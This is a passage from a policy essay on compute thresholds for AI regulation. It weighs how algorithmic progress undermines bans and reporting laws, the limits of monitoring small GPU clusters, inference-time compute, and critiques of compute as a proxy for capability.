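Barnett explains that a ban on large training runs depends on two conditions: dangerous models must need clusters large enough for governments to monitor, and any model that developers can train below the threshold must be safe. Better algorithms undermine both. Lowering the threshold restores the second condition, but governments can't enforce the new limit if developers can exceed it on unmonitored chips. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

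Governments would lose track well before that point. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest its draft would leave unmonitored, "probably isn't reliably monitorable". MIRI's limit is already the strictest of its kind proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the only other two that regulate clusters by speed start at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

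The available tools work best on large sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training AI or modelling the climate. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. Sixteen H100s, drawing up to 700 watts each, would use at most about 270 kilowatt-hours a day, which is easy to miss in an office or a factory.

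A meter inside each chip could count operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. In that time, a threshold that fell threefold a year would shrink by a factor of at least 400, and the chips already in use would still have no meter.

Existing chips are also hard to find. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no records and that governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. Developers could also train one model across many small clusters linked over the internet. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled team might disguise its traffic.

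Low thresholds would weaken a reporting law less dramatically. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on companies to report their own compute figures. Established companies would probably continue to report, since they sell their models openly and have a lot to lose. But the regulator would have little chance of finding an unknown group that secretly trained a model in a week.

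### What a floor would concede

A law could set a floor below which the threshold never falls. The monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP in MIRI's draft is similar, and the EU might stop at 10^23, its usual minimum for a general-purpose model. A reporting law with heavy duties could stop at 10^24, where a training run still costs about a million dollars.

Once the threshold reaches the floor, it is fixed again, and the effective compute of the models it allows grows by a factor of g every year. Suppose a ban starts at 10^24 FLOP and has a floor of 10^22. Two years after reaching the floor, it would allow models equivalent to those trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the ban began if g is 3, or with 10^26 FLOP if g is 10. A law with a floor therefore delays the capability it was written to control but eventually permits it.

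For a ban, the need for monitoring suggests a much higher floor. At MIRI's speeds, 16 H100s running for a year perform 5 × 10^23 operations, so a patient group could secretly break any limit below that. MIRI's starting threshold is twice as high, but it would fall to that level in less than eight months if g is 3, and in less than four if g is 10.

A limit below 5 × 10^23 FLOP would still have some effect, because most companies obey the law and an employee might report one that didn't. But rival governments could no longer verify that everyone was complying, which a treaty depends on. To go lower, they would have to monitor even smaller groups of chips or slow the research that makes lower limits necessary, as MIRI proposes. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

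### Is compute too weak a proxy?

The case for a falling threshold assumes that training compute is a reasonable guide to capability. Critics argue that it isn't, and that lowering the threshold on a schedule doesn't fix that problem.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made the best-known version of this case. At the time, no released model had passed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and only a handful had passed the EU's. Hooker argued that small models were increasingly beating large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B. Better data, post-training and letting models do more work when answering had all made them stronger with little extra compute. Researchers were also bad at predicting which abilities would appear at a given scale, so nobody could justify one threshold over another. Hooker recommended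 a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

Comparing model sizes overstates the problem, because compute also depends on how much text a model trains on. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but the smaller model trained on about four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times the compute. Llama-3 8B also came out seven months later. That kind of improvement is algorithmic progress, so this part of Hooker's case is a good argument against a fixed threshold but not against a falling one.

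#### Compute used after training

The objection about the compute a model uses to answer prompts is harder to rebut. In January 2025, soon after the first reasoning models came out, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that the EU's threshold might miss the real source of new capabilities. The AI Act counts reinforcement learning before release, which covers part of the gain, but not the compute that customers later use to run the model.

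*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same gap in the American order and the UK's voluntary approach. Ansari suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best.

More recent data suggest that this would take much more computation for each use. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond's science questions in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, although the token counts differ only 14-fold. At either rate, the hundredfold reduction in training compute in Ansari's example would take roughly 200 to 600 times as much computation for each use,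 if it were possible at all.

Extra reasoning may not fully make up for less training compute, because its benefit eventually levels off. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period studied, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. How well reasoning substitutes for training compute also depends on the task. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on an easier test of software tool use. However, the data are thin and don't cover producing many answers and choosing among them. Newer models can also use more tokens before their scores level off.

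Developers could also use long reasoning to write better training data, train a new model of the same size on it, and repeat, which Ruiloba Portilla finds more worrying. The cost of running one set of benchmarks fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year, so good synthetic data is becoming much cheaper to produce. There is no direct evidence that companies have completed the whole loop. If they did, the gain would appear in an index as faster algorithmic progress, but only after someone released or tested the new models.

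#### What a schedule can and can't repair

A falling threshold corrects for the average improvement in methods, but not for differences between models trained at the same time, some of which get far more capability from each operation than others.

Epoch AI's work gives a rough idea of how large those differences are. When a company doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. So among models of similar efficiency, compute and general ability are fairly closely linked. But Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they may not follow the same pattern. General benchmarks may also be a poor measure of a specialised danger.

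Heim and Koessler give the usual defence of compute thresholds, which is that compute is only a first filter and later tests decide which models to restrict. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, adds that without the filter every start-up would have to pay for tests on every model. Ansari is much more critical of thresholds but also considers them a useful first screen.

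This answers the complaint that thresholds burden harmless models, because a harmless model passes its tests. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody tests. Transformer suggests also covering models whose capabilities match those above the threshold, as SB 1047 once did, and concedes that this is "a bit of a fudge". Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but requires more tests.

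The defence doesn't work for a ban like MIRI's, in which compute decides what is legal. A ban therefore needs a margin for unusually efficient models. Starting the threshold five times lower would cover the top of Epoch AI's range, though not a model that improved greatly after training.

No margin or schedule would help if companies stopped training larger base models and kept improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute. In this scenario, described by Erben and colleagues, capabilities would rise while total compute barely changed, and even a drastic cut to the threshold would catch many ordinary models without singling out the dangerous ones. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Regulators could watch for it by repeating Epoch AI's test every year with reasoning models included. If the typical error grew from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10 or more, compute would no longer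 be a useful way to choose which models to examine.
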